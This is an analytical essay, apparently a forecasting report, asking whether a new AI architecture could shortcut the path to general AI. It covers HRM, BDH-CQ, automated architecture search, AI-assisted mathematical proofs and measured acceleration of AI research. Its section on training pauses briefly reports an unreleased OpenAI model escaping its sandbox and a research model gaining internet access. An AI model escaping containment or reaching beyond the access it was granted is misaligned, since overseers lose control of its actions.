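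Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the AI company Pathway, argues in an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience and that developers have glued written reasoning on top of them. Pathway built one of the two systems that people have presented as evidence of a much more efficient method, and the other is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

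### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It had only 27 million parameters, and Sapient reported that it scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on about 1,000 tasks. Sapient attributed the score to a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow planner network and a fast worker network take turns updating a shared set of numbers. Posts about the model on X drew more than 4 million views.

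ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes what happened when the foundation tested the model itself. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
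| Allow one round of revision instead of none | Gain of 13 points |
| Allow eight passes over each answer instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles | 31%, down from 41% |

The planner and worker therefore contributed little. The transformer came close to HRM without any tuning, and HRM used more compute, so the remaining gap may not be due to HRM's design. Most of the benefit came from a loop that fed each attempted answer back into the model for revision. ARC Prize notes that this loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also repeated its calculations.

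The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against HRM being a general learning method. HRM trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would later be tested on, although it never saw the test answers. When solving a puzzle, it received the new grid and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the examples, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose label it hadn't seen in training. ARC Prize concluded that most of its performance came from memorising how to solve those tasks.

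Later work supports this reading. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, dropped the hierarchy and used a single network with about 7 million parameters. It still scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also cites analyses suggesting that the gains come from repetition rather than hierarchy. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) trace much of the Tiny Recursive Model's score to solving many altered copies of each puzzle and voting on the answer.

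Repeated revision is useful, and very small networks can evidently do more with it than most people expected. But both models did badly when the puzzles got harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared seven systems on the first two versions of the test and found that their scores fell by between 23% and 77% from the first version to the second. On the figures above, the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell by 82% and HRM's by 94%.

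### BDH-CQ

Pathway's system avoids one of HRM's main limitations. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model with 150 million parameters that learns the rule of a new puzzle from its examples, without any retraining. It reads the examples one at a time and updates a memory, S, after each:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Here Dₜ is the example at step t, and U is a procedure that the model learned in training. The model then works on the new grid by repeatedly updating a separate workspace, H, while the finished memory stays fixed:

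Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

After a set number of rounds, it turns the workspace into an answer. With two attempts allowed, it solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (29.5%), at a calculated cost of $0.0007 each.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 32% (hidden puzzles) | $1.48 |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% (public puzzles) | $0.0007 |
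| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | Undisclosed | 34.2% | $0.04, or about $0.008 after a price cut |

Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that BDH-CQ cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, and that scientists saw it as the start of a "post-transformer" era. The factor of 11 compares BDH-CQ's headline cost with Luna's reduced price. But the BDH-CQ paper also reports a run with the same score at $0.0027 a puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ only about three times cheaper. Both comparisons also set the price customers pay for Luna against Pathway's estimate of hardware costs.

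More importantly, the two systems do very different jobs. Luna is a general language model that can also write programs and answer questions about law. Pathway trained BDH-CQ specifically on puzzles like those in the test, so its lower cost is unsurprising. BDH-CQ also solves less than a third of a test on which the best language models score over 97%.

Some of its abilities do look general. After examples in which a line extended by one to three squares, it correctly extended lines by up to eight. It also learned new colour codes perfectly. But it was worse at sorting longer rows of bars by height. After examples with two to four bars, it was nearly perfect with five, but got only 8 of 24 right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. It learned to swap two colours in only 26 of 72 cases, and never swapped them and moved the pattern at the same time.

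The paper also reports that the model solved about 60% of ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, but these were among its training data. An audit described as independent confirmed the ARC-AGI-1 score, but the auditors are co-authors of the paper. They also had no access to the model's parameters, so they could check that the service gave correct answers but not why. Pathway has kept the exact update rules and training recipe secret, so nobody else can build the model and find out which part matters, as ARC Prize did with HRM.

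Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but they give no data. Taken literally, this would mean that the model improves with size about as fast as a transformer does, so any advantage would not grow with size. The design may also be fairly close to a transformer. Pathway's earlier BDH model used *linear attention*, a form of attention that needs less computation and counts as a transformer in Manifold's market on the first general AI.

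### How to tell a shortcut from a false alarm

Most of these problems would have shown up if the developers had trained the new design and a good transformer on the same data with the same compute. Both also need similar effort in choosing settings, since developers tend to spend more time on their own invention. The transformer nearly matched HRM in ARC Prize's comparison, even though the comparison slightly favored HRM. BDH-CQ's headline comparison is with finished products, so it can't separate the benefit of the design from the benefit of training on one kind of puzzle.

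Developers also need to test their models at several sizes, because an advantage can shrink or grow with scale (see "How much of AI's own progress came from a few new ideas?"). A hundredfold range in training compute would be a reasonable minimum. Developers should publish every result in that range, including the disappointing ones.

The tasks should come from someone other than the developers. Hidden puzzles are better than public ones, and a harder version that appears after the model is finished is better still. To support a claim about general AI, the tests also need to cover many kinds of work, because a specialised program can be thousands of times more efficient at one task without being any closer to doing others.

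Finally, an outside group should train the model from scratch and get similar results. Running the developers' finished model, as Pathway's auditors did, is much weaker evidence. HRM's code was public, so outsiders took only about two months to discover what was really responsible for its score.

The transformer would have done well on these checks in 2017, which suggests they aren't too strict for a new idea to pass. Its inventors tested it on standard public translation tasks, using the same training data as their rivals and far less compute. They tried two main sizes and released their code. By the following spring, Sasha Rush, who bet against transformers several years later, had published a working reimplementation with a line-by-line explanation. The transformer would have been weakest on breadth, since the original paper covered only translation and one other language task.

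A company that found a real shortcut might not publish anything outsiders could check. Outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a small company matching the leading models with far fewer chips. The reaction to DeepSeek R1 showed how easily people can misread such signs, so outsiders would also need a good estimate of how much ordinary progress had already reduced the cost of reaching that performance.

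## Does AI that does research make a shortcut more likely?

The historical rates of surprise all come from work by human researchers. If AI systems can do research, companies could soon run many more searches for new methods than people ever have, and the old rates would be too low. Altman had this in mind when he said he would use AI to look for the transformer's successor. If that search succeeded, language models would have helped produce their own replacement, much as the archive of solved protein structures made AlphaFold 2 possible.

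AI that does research makes a shortcut more likely only if it speeds up the search for new paradigms more than it speeds up the known route of improving language models. Suppose the chance of finding a shortcut is 1% a year and the known route needs another ten years, which gives an overall chance of about 10%. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the annual chance rises to 2%, but the known route now takes five years, so the overall chance is still about 10%. If AI makes the search for new paradigms ten times as fast but only doubles the pace of the known route, the overall chance rises to about 41%.

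### What have AI systems found when they looked for better AI?

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that design and test architectures. The search began with DeltaNet, a human design that uses linear attention. One agent read notes on published research and earlier experiments, then proposed a change and wrote the code for it. Another trained a small model with the new design and fixed any errors. A third compared the result with earlier ones and added to the notes. According to *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which appears to cover the same search, the notes started with about 150 entries from 100 papers. The researchers had to test for designs that let a model see the words it was supposed to predict.

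The agents ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly 11 each. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the search would cost about $40,000. In a further round of tests, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. The best beat it by 0.97 percentage points, nearly three times the gain of Mamba-2, a design by human researchers.

This is cheap and useful engineering, but none of the 105 designs is a new paradigm. They are all variations on linear attention that learn by predicting text. The researchers had chosen the starting point, the part of the model to change and the tests, so the agents had little chance of finding anything else. The gain is also small compared with the 2.65 points by which the hybrid in the Nvidia-led experiment beat an ordinary transformer, though the two experiments used different tests. The best score out of so many attempts is also probably partly due to luck.

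Newer agents can search with far fewer experiments. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a team of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra had a budget of only 80 experiments. After each agent had taken one turn, a formula gave more turns to agents whose ideas had done well, but still gave some to the others. The agents tested designs in models of about 150 million parameters, and the researchers then tested the best one at 1.3 billion. Designs that needed more computation were trained on less text, which makes the comparison fairer. But this search was also limited to linear attention.

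Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on many kinds of computer programs. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic scorer runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice. Anyone can check the new procedure by working through the algebra. Applying it repeatedly to larger grids increases the saving, but only to about 12% for grids of 4,096 by 4,096.

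Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These improvements are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they make existing systems slightly more efficient rather than replacing them.

Another DeepMind team came closer to a new learning method with a learned rule for reinforcement learning, published in *Nature* in 2025. People normally write the formula for how a program should change after a success or failure, but the team used a second neural network to produce those changes. Many copies of a game-playing program learned under this rule, and an automatic procedure adjusted the second network so that the copies would learn better. The resulting rule beat the leading human-designed rules on 57 Atari games. A version trained on a wider range of games also did well on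 games not used in its training.

The team released code, so outsiders can test the rule. The result is good evidence that an automatic search can improve on a part of AI that experts had refined for decades. But people designed the game-playing program and chose the rule's inputs and what it could change. The program also needed hundreds of millions of frames of each game, so it learned far less efficiently than a person does.

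All these searches relied on a quick automatic score. They can find an improvement when it shows up in a small test. A new paradigm might score badly until it had years of development, and no program can yet calculate how close a half-working idea is to general AI.

### How much did AI need new ideas to solve mathematical problems?

Mathematics is much better suited to automatic search than AI research is. A mathematician needs no training runs, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that people used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and November 2026.

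In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had settled the Jacobian conjecture with the company's model, Claude, by finding a counterexample. The conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It is that another polynomial map can always reverse the first if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. To confirm a counterexample, somebody only has to calculate the determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions the result as Alpöge's claim and doesn't name anyone who checked it. The counterexample alone wouldn't show whether Claude had a new idea or tried a very large number of maps.

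More is known about how Claude produced a result on the Riemann hypothesis in August. The hypothesis is that the points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from a simple, well-understood set. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic describes a 54-hour session in which one person talked to a copy of Claude that sent out other copies to do the mathematics. Each of these had to test its argument on similar formulas for which the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that also worked for those formulas had to contain a mistake.

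One copy had the task of limiting how many zeros could lie off the line. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* shows that this copy wrote out the main argument less than two and a half hours after receiving its instructions. It then listed ways the argument might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The coordinator also expected the argument to be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a computer-checkable proof, and that the specialists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper at short notice. The argument looks more like an idea than a list of cases, although it took a broad search to find it.

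Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself about three months after Scientific American wrote that one was no closer than it had been a week earlier. Anthropic hadn't expected the August techniques to lead to such a proof.

#### Two results from OpenAI

In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. ETV Bharat reports that the company spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem, and Buckmaster said OpenAI had followed their route. Critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. Many people find the solution credible, but it has no formal recognition yet. If Buckmaster is right, the agents mainly carried out an enormous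 search in a direction people had already chosen.

In October the company announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and rules out zeros in a strip near the edge of the region where they could lie. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had "toyed with" but hadn't put together. In this it resembles the attack on SIKE, which relied on a crucial theorem that had been available for 25 years.

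#### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge published his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. They ran several checking programs on an exported copy, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such programs can have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different people have written versions in different programming languages, so the versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

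The checkers also confirmed that Alpöge had proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, since a correct proof of something slightly easier would matter much less. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate check of all 175,187 files, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He found that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize.

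The proof is almost certainly correct, but nobody can yet say how original it is. Keating thinks at first glance that its ingredients are completely different from those in OpenAI's proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell whether it is a conceptual breakthrough or a skilful use of existing techniques. The proof's length doesn't show how original it is, because one team has already cut it to about 76,000 lines (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026). Alpöge chose the general approach and credits Claude with technical steps beyond his own command of the subject. One example is Claude's suggestion for how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026).

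The proof bears directly on the case for a shortcut, because the Riemann hypothesis was Byrnes's example of a problem whose answer could stay hidden from very able people. AI has now helped to find an answer that had stayed hidden for 167 years, so a long human failure is weaker evidence than it used to be that a problem will stay unsolved. (The half-life of conjectures is discussed in "How is a probability worked out from these records?", and the encryption discoveries of 2026 in "What does code-breaking show about unexpected algorithms?".)

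But a finished proof, like a broken code, is easy to check, while a better learning algorithm is not.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI's role in research appears to be growing rapidly, according to the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, and people supervised the research. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

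An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two cases can't establish a general rate, and the makers of both models have since released stronger ones. Still, the agents fell short on the judgement needed for open-ended research, and a search for a new paradigm would depend on that judgement even more.

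Surveys of staff are hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a risk report from Anthropic in May and thought the company's survey provided little evidence. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and to the wording and lack of detail in the questions, and pointed out that people are bad at answering such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

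#### Did Anthropic's pace double?

Anthropic estimated in its August public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than double. In September it again reported no sustained doubling. News stories in November, including The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, said that its pace had doubled. The stories trace back to a single source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

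METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several of the resulting figures:

| Measure | Estimated speed-up |
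|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers on the index | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The change between September and November was smaller than it appeared in headlines. In the private version of its August document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also had newer,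 unreleased models to include, and an earlier estimate without them was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The errors in these estimates are large enough that "not yet two" and "about two" could easily describe the same rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. If all of a company's employees really were 12 times as productive, the company should have sped up by more than a factor of two unless something else was limiting it.

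The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Outsiders also can't verify much of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up might help others go faster. A secret new technique could be part of the explanation, but METR guesses that everything except AI accounts for only about a fifth of the speed-up.

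Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Bio Anchors* and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks full automation of AI research may be less than a year away. That could bring general AI much sooner by the known route, but it wouldn't count as a shortcut because a shortcut requires a different technique. Most of the gain so far comes from AI assisting people, which is more relevant to the chance of a shortcut. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

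### Experiments still need compute

AI can produce ideas far faster than anyone can test them. Suppose a company tested each of ASI-Arch's 1,773 designs at the scale of GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, one test would take almost six days and all of them would take 28 years.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the compute available for experiments, each measured against today's level. If labour and compute are about equally important and neither easily replaces the other, the speed of research might be

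1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

Ten times the labour with the same compute makes research 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour would only double its speed. If extra labour could fully replace compute, ten times the labour would make research 5.5 times as fast.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in 2025 with data from four AI companies. Labour could readily replace compute in one version of their model, but not in another that assumed useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of compute, data or ideas over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the project and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

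Companies can save compute by testing ideas on small models, as ASI-Arch did. But an automatic search that kept only the designs that performed best at the smallest size could have rejected the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM appeared only with scale.

AI could also make this problem less serious. Agents could train every promising design at five or six small sizes and keep those whose advantage grew with size, which human researchers rarely have the patience to do for hundreds of ideas. The agents could also retest old designs from forgotten papers more fairly. The results wouldn't prove how a design would perform at full scale, but they would help a company choose the few ideas to test in an expensive run.

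### What will companies ask AI researchers to look for?

A company with a million agents has reasons to assign them to improving its current models. Improvements bring in revenue within months, and existing tests quickly show whether a change has helped. A new paradigm might take years to match a language model at anything. OpenAI's stated goal for its automated researcher, due by March 2028, is to "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as The Indian Express quotes it. Deep learning can include designs very unlike the transformer, but the phrase doesn't suggest a search for something to replace neural networks.

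Agents may also favor familiar methods even when not told to. They learned about AI from papers mostly about transformers and related architectures, and ASI-Arch began with notes from that literature. An agent asked for an original idea may produce a new combination of known parts, but that could be enough for a shortcut, since the transformer was itself such a combination.

If language models stopped improving, companies would have a strong reason to try other methods and large numbers of skilled agents to try them with. A shortcut found then could still lead to general AI before the roadmap's date if the slowdown came early. Cheap research labour also lets smaller groups try ideas that the leading companies ignore. A university department could afford a search at ASI-Arch's cost, but not the work of developing a promising result into general AI, which a larger company would probably have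 to take over.

METR's doubling is a reasonable basis for doubling the yearly hazard rate, but it also shortens the roadmap, so the total chance of a shortcut changes little. Justifying a much higher estimate would require evidence that AI is especially good at finding new paradigms. The mathematical results are the best such evidence so far, but the searches for better AI have mostly found small improvements to existing designs.

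## How much time would a shortcut save?

Faster progress on the known route also makes a shortcut less valuable, because a shortcut can save only the time still needed on that route. After a new method is found, somebody still has to recognise that it is good, test it at larger sizes, train it at full scale and turn the result into something people can use. Progress on the known route continues in the meantime.

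### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer paper came out in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT almost five and a half years later, in November 2022. Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that most of this time was spent on scaling. That seems only partly right. OpenAI published its first transformer language model, GPT, after a year. Two years later it had GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, nearly 100,000 times as much compute as the smaller transformer in the original paper. Over the last two and a half years, OpenAI continued scaling but also learned to train models to follow instructions. Testing took time as well. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March.

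The transformer was also easy to recognise, since it beat its rivals on public tests straight away. The LSTM, by contrast, was published in 1997 but wasn't used at large scale in speech recognition and translation until the mid-2010s. A method that looks ordinary in small tests could take just as long to be widely adopted.

### Turning a gain into years

Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the compute. Developers on the known route will get the same result once their effective compute has grown tenfold, so the new method is ahead by however long that takes:

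time saved = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

The gain is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that the new method then improves at the same yearly rate as the old one.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also rises threefold a year, towards the low end of the estimates, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A shortcut that makes training ten times more efficient then saves ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

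The known route would be slower if companies stopped increasing their spending. They would still benefit from better chips, whose performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. With the same threefold gain in efficiency, effective compute would grow about 4.5 times a year.

| Known route | Yearly growth of effective compute | Saved by a tenfold gain | Saved by a thousandfold gain |
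|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5 times, efficiency 3 times | 15 | 0.85 years | 2.6 years |
| Flat spending, efficiency still grows 3 times | 4.5 | 1.5 years | 4.6 years |
| Flat spending, efficiency slows down too | 1.96 | 3.4 years | 10.3 years |

The last row applies a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so in the long run the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute growth of 1.49 times a year is about a quarter as fast as growth of 5 times, so efficiency would grow by about 1.3 times a year instead of 3. The model leaves out research labour, so this row is too pessimistic about the known route if AI researchers can find better methods without much more compute.

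The same discovery would therefore save about four times as much time at the slowest pace as at the fastest. To save the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, a method would need an almost 600-billion-fold gain at the fastest pace, but only a little over 800-fold at the slowest. Hardly any imaginable method could bring general AI ten years ahead of a roadmap while companies are still expanding as fast as they have since 2020.

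Spending may well slow down. Whitfill and his co-authors used OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028, to forecast METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of the tasks (measured by how long they take skilled people) that AI completes half the time. In their forecast, slower compute growth would delay a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. The exact years depend on a trend that ended in 2025, but the four-year delay shows how much a slowdown could matter.

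The formula gives the maximum time saved, because it leaves out the time needed to find and develop the method. If the known route will reach general AI in five years, a shortcut that is found in two years and takes two more to develop saves at most one year, however efficient it is. If the known route will take twenty years, the same delays would hardly matter.

### Discoveries that change the rate of progress

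A discovery that speeds up all later progress can save much more time than a single large gain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, illustrates this with delays. Halving the horizon once would delay AI's ability to complete one-month tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the horizon's doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

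Reasoning models may have been a discovery of this kind, because Epoch AI's index of AI ability has risen faster since they appeared. But it is hard to tell a faster trend from a one-off gain at the time. The METR paper warns that the gains of 2024 and 2025 from training models as agents could have been a one-time boost, after which progress would slow again.

### When the formula fails

If the new method can do something the old one can't do at any scale, no amount of extra compute on the known route can match it. The gain and the time saved are then both infinite, which is meaningless. It makes more sense to compare with the date on the roadmap.

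The formula can also give a very wrong answer if the gain depends on scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. With effective compute growing 15 times a year, the roughly sixfold advantage at 10^15 FLOP would save about eight months. Epoch AI extends the curve to 10^23 FLOP and gets an advantage of over 20,000 times, which would save more than three and a half years. The estimate should use the gain at the scale where the method reaches general AI, but nobody can measure that in advance.

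### Could a new method use the chips that already exist?

Much of the transformer's five-year delay came from having to build bigger systems, and a new method might avoid that. This argument predates transformers. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined the idea that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their conclusion that if computing power is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the hardware its builders can afford, and extra copies will have to wait for more chips. If the obstacle is a missing idea, hardware will keep improving until somebody has the idea, and they can then run many copies immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses its title term for this second situation.

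A shortcut would probably create a hardware overhang, because companies have already built so much computing capacity for language models. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world total in January. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Suppose language models need 10^29 FLOP to reach general AI. Running at 40% of full speed, Colossus 2 would take more than five years to do that computation, but a method that needed a thousandth as much would take about two days. If one copy of the finished system needed ten H100s, the data centre could then run 150,000 copies at once.

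Alexander similarly expects that if somebody finds the next paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

Byrnes expects his brain-like method to improve very fast once it starts to work. He guesses that between 0 and 30 person-years of research would take it from its first impressive results to far beyond human ability. Sixty people could do 30 person-years of work in six months if they could divide it up. They might not be able to, because experiments have to happen in order, as Sandberg's post argues. Sandberg thinks 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten.

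Existing chips might also suit a new method badly. They are best at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. If a new method ran at 4% of a chip's full speed instead of 40%, a thousandfold saving in arithmetic would become a hundredfold saving in time, and the developers would lose 0.85 years of their lead at the fastest pace in the table. Chips are also improving in ways that particularly help current models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. But faster memory and better connections between chips account for some of this, and they would help many other methods too. A company could design new chips for a method that needed them, but that usually takes years. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.

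Engineers would also have to rewrite the software that splits training across thousands of chips, and find settings that keep large runs stable. They have had nine years to do this for transformers, and more than four years passed between the first GPT and ChatGPT. AI can now write much of the code, and compute is far more plentiful than in 2017, so a reasonable guess is that it would take a year or two to get from recognising the idea to releasing a product.

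### Would companies go ahead immediately?

The leading AI companies have recently delayed training even when they had the chips and a method that worked. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The company paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

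Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first and wasn't reacting to an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

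Six weeks is a long time in that race but very little compared with the time a large shortcut would save. At the fastest pace in the table, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks. A company with a completely new method might wait much longer, because it would know less about how such systems go wrong. Or it might hurry, for fear that somebody else would find the same idea. If governments or companies held back only the largest training runs, progress on the known route would slow while small experiments with other methods continued, which would make a shortcut more valuable.

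### Who could use a method that needs little compute?

The number of groups able to train general AI depends on how much compute the new method needs in total, not just on how much it saves. These figures assume H100s running at 40% of full speed and renting for $2 an hour.

| Final training run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in a month | Cost | Who could pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | About 10 million | $14 billion | A few of the richest companies and states |
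| 10^26 | About 100,000 | $140 million | Many large companies and governments |
| 10^24 | About 1,000 | $1.4 million | A small company or a well-funded university group |
| 10^22 | About 10 | $14,000 | Many individuals |

Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP or less is close to the bottom row. The costs leave out failed experiments, which could easily cost much more than the final run. So the first group to succeed might still be a large company, and others could follow cheaply if the company published the method or someone leaked it.

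Forecasters who count compute would get little warning of a shortcut. They can watch companies spend two years building a giant data centre, but they couldn't distinguish a project that rents a thousand chips from any other customer. They could still use compute to estimate when the known route will reach general AI, but they would have to look for a shortcut in research results.

### Rules based on compute

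Laws based on training compute have a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028, so the usual worry is that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. But a shortcut could produce general AI below the threshold. If language models would need 10^29 FLOP, a new method would have to be more than 10,000 times as efficient to fall below it. Byrnes's method would be below it by a factor of 500. The Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as risky, but officials would have to know about the model.

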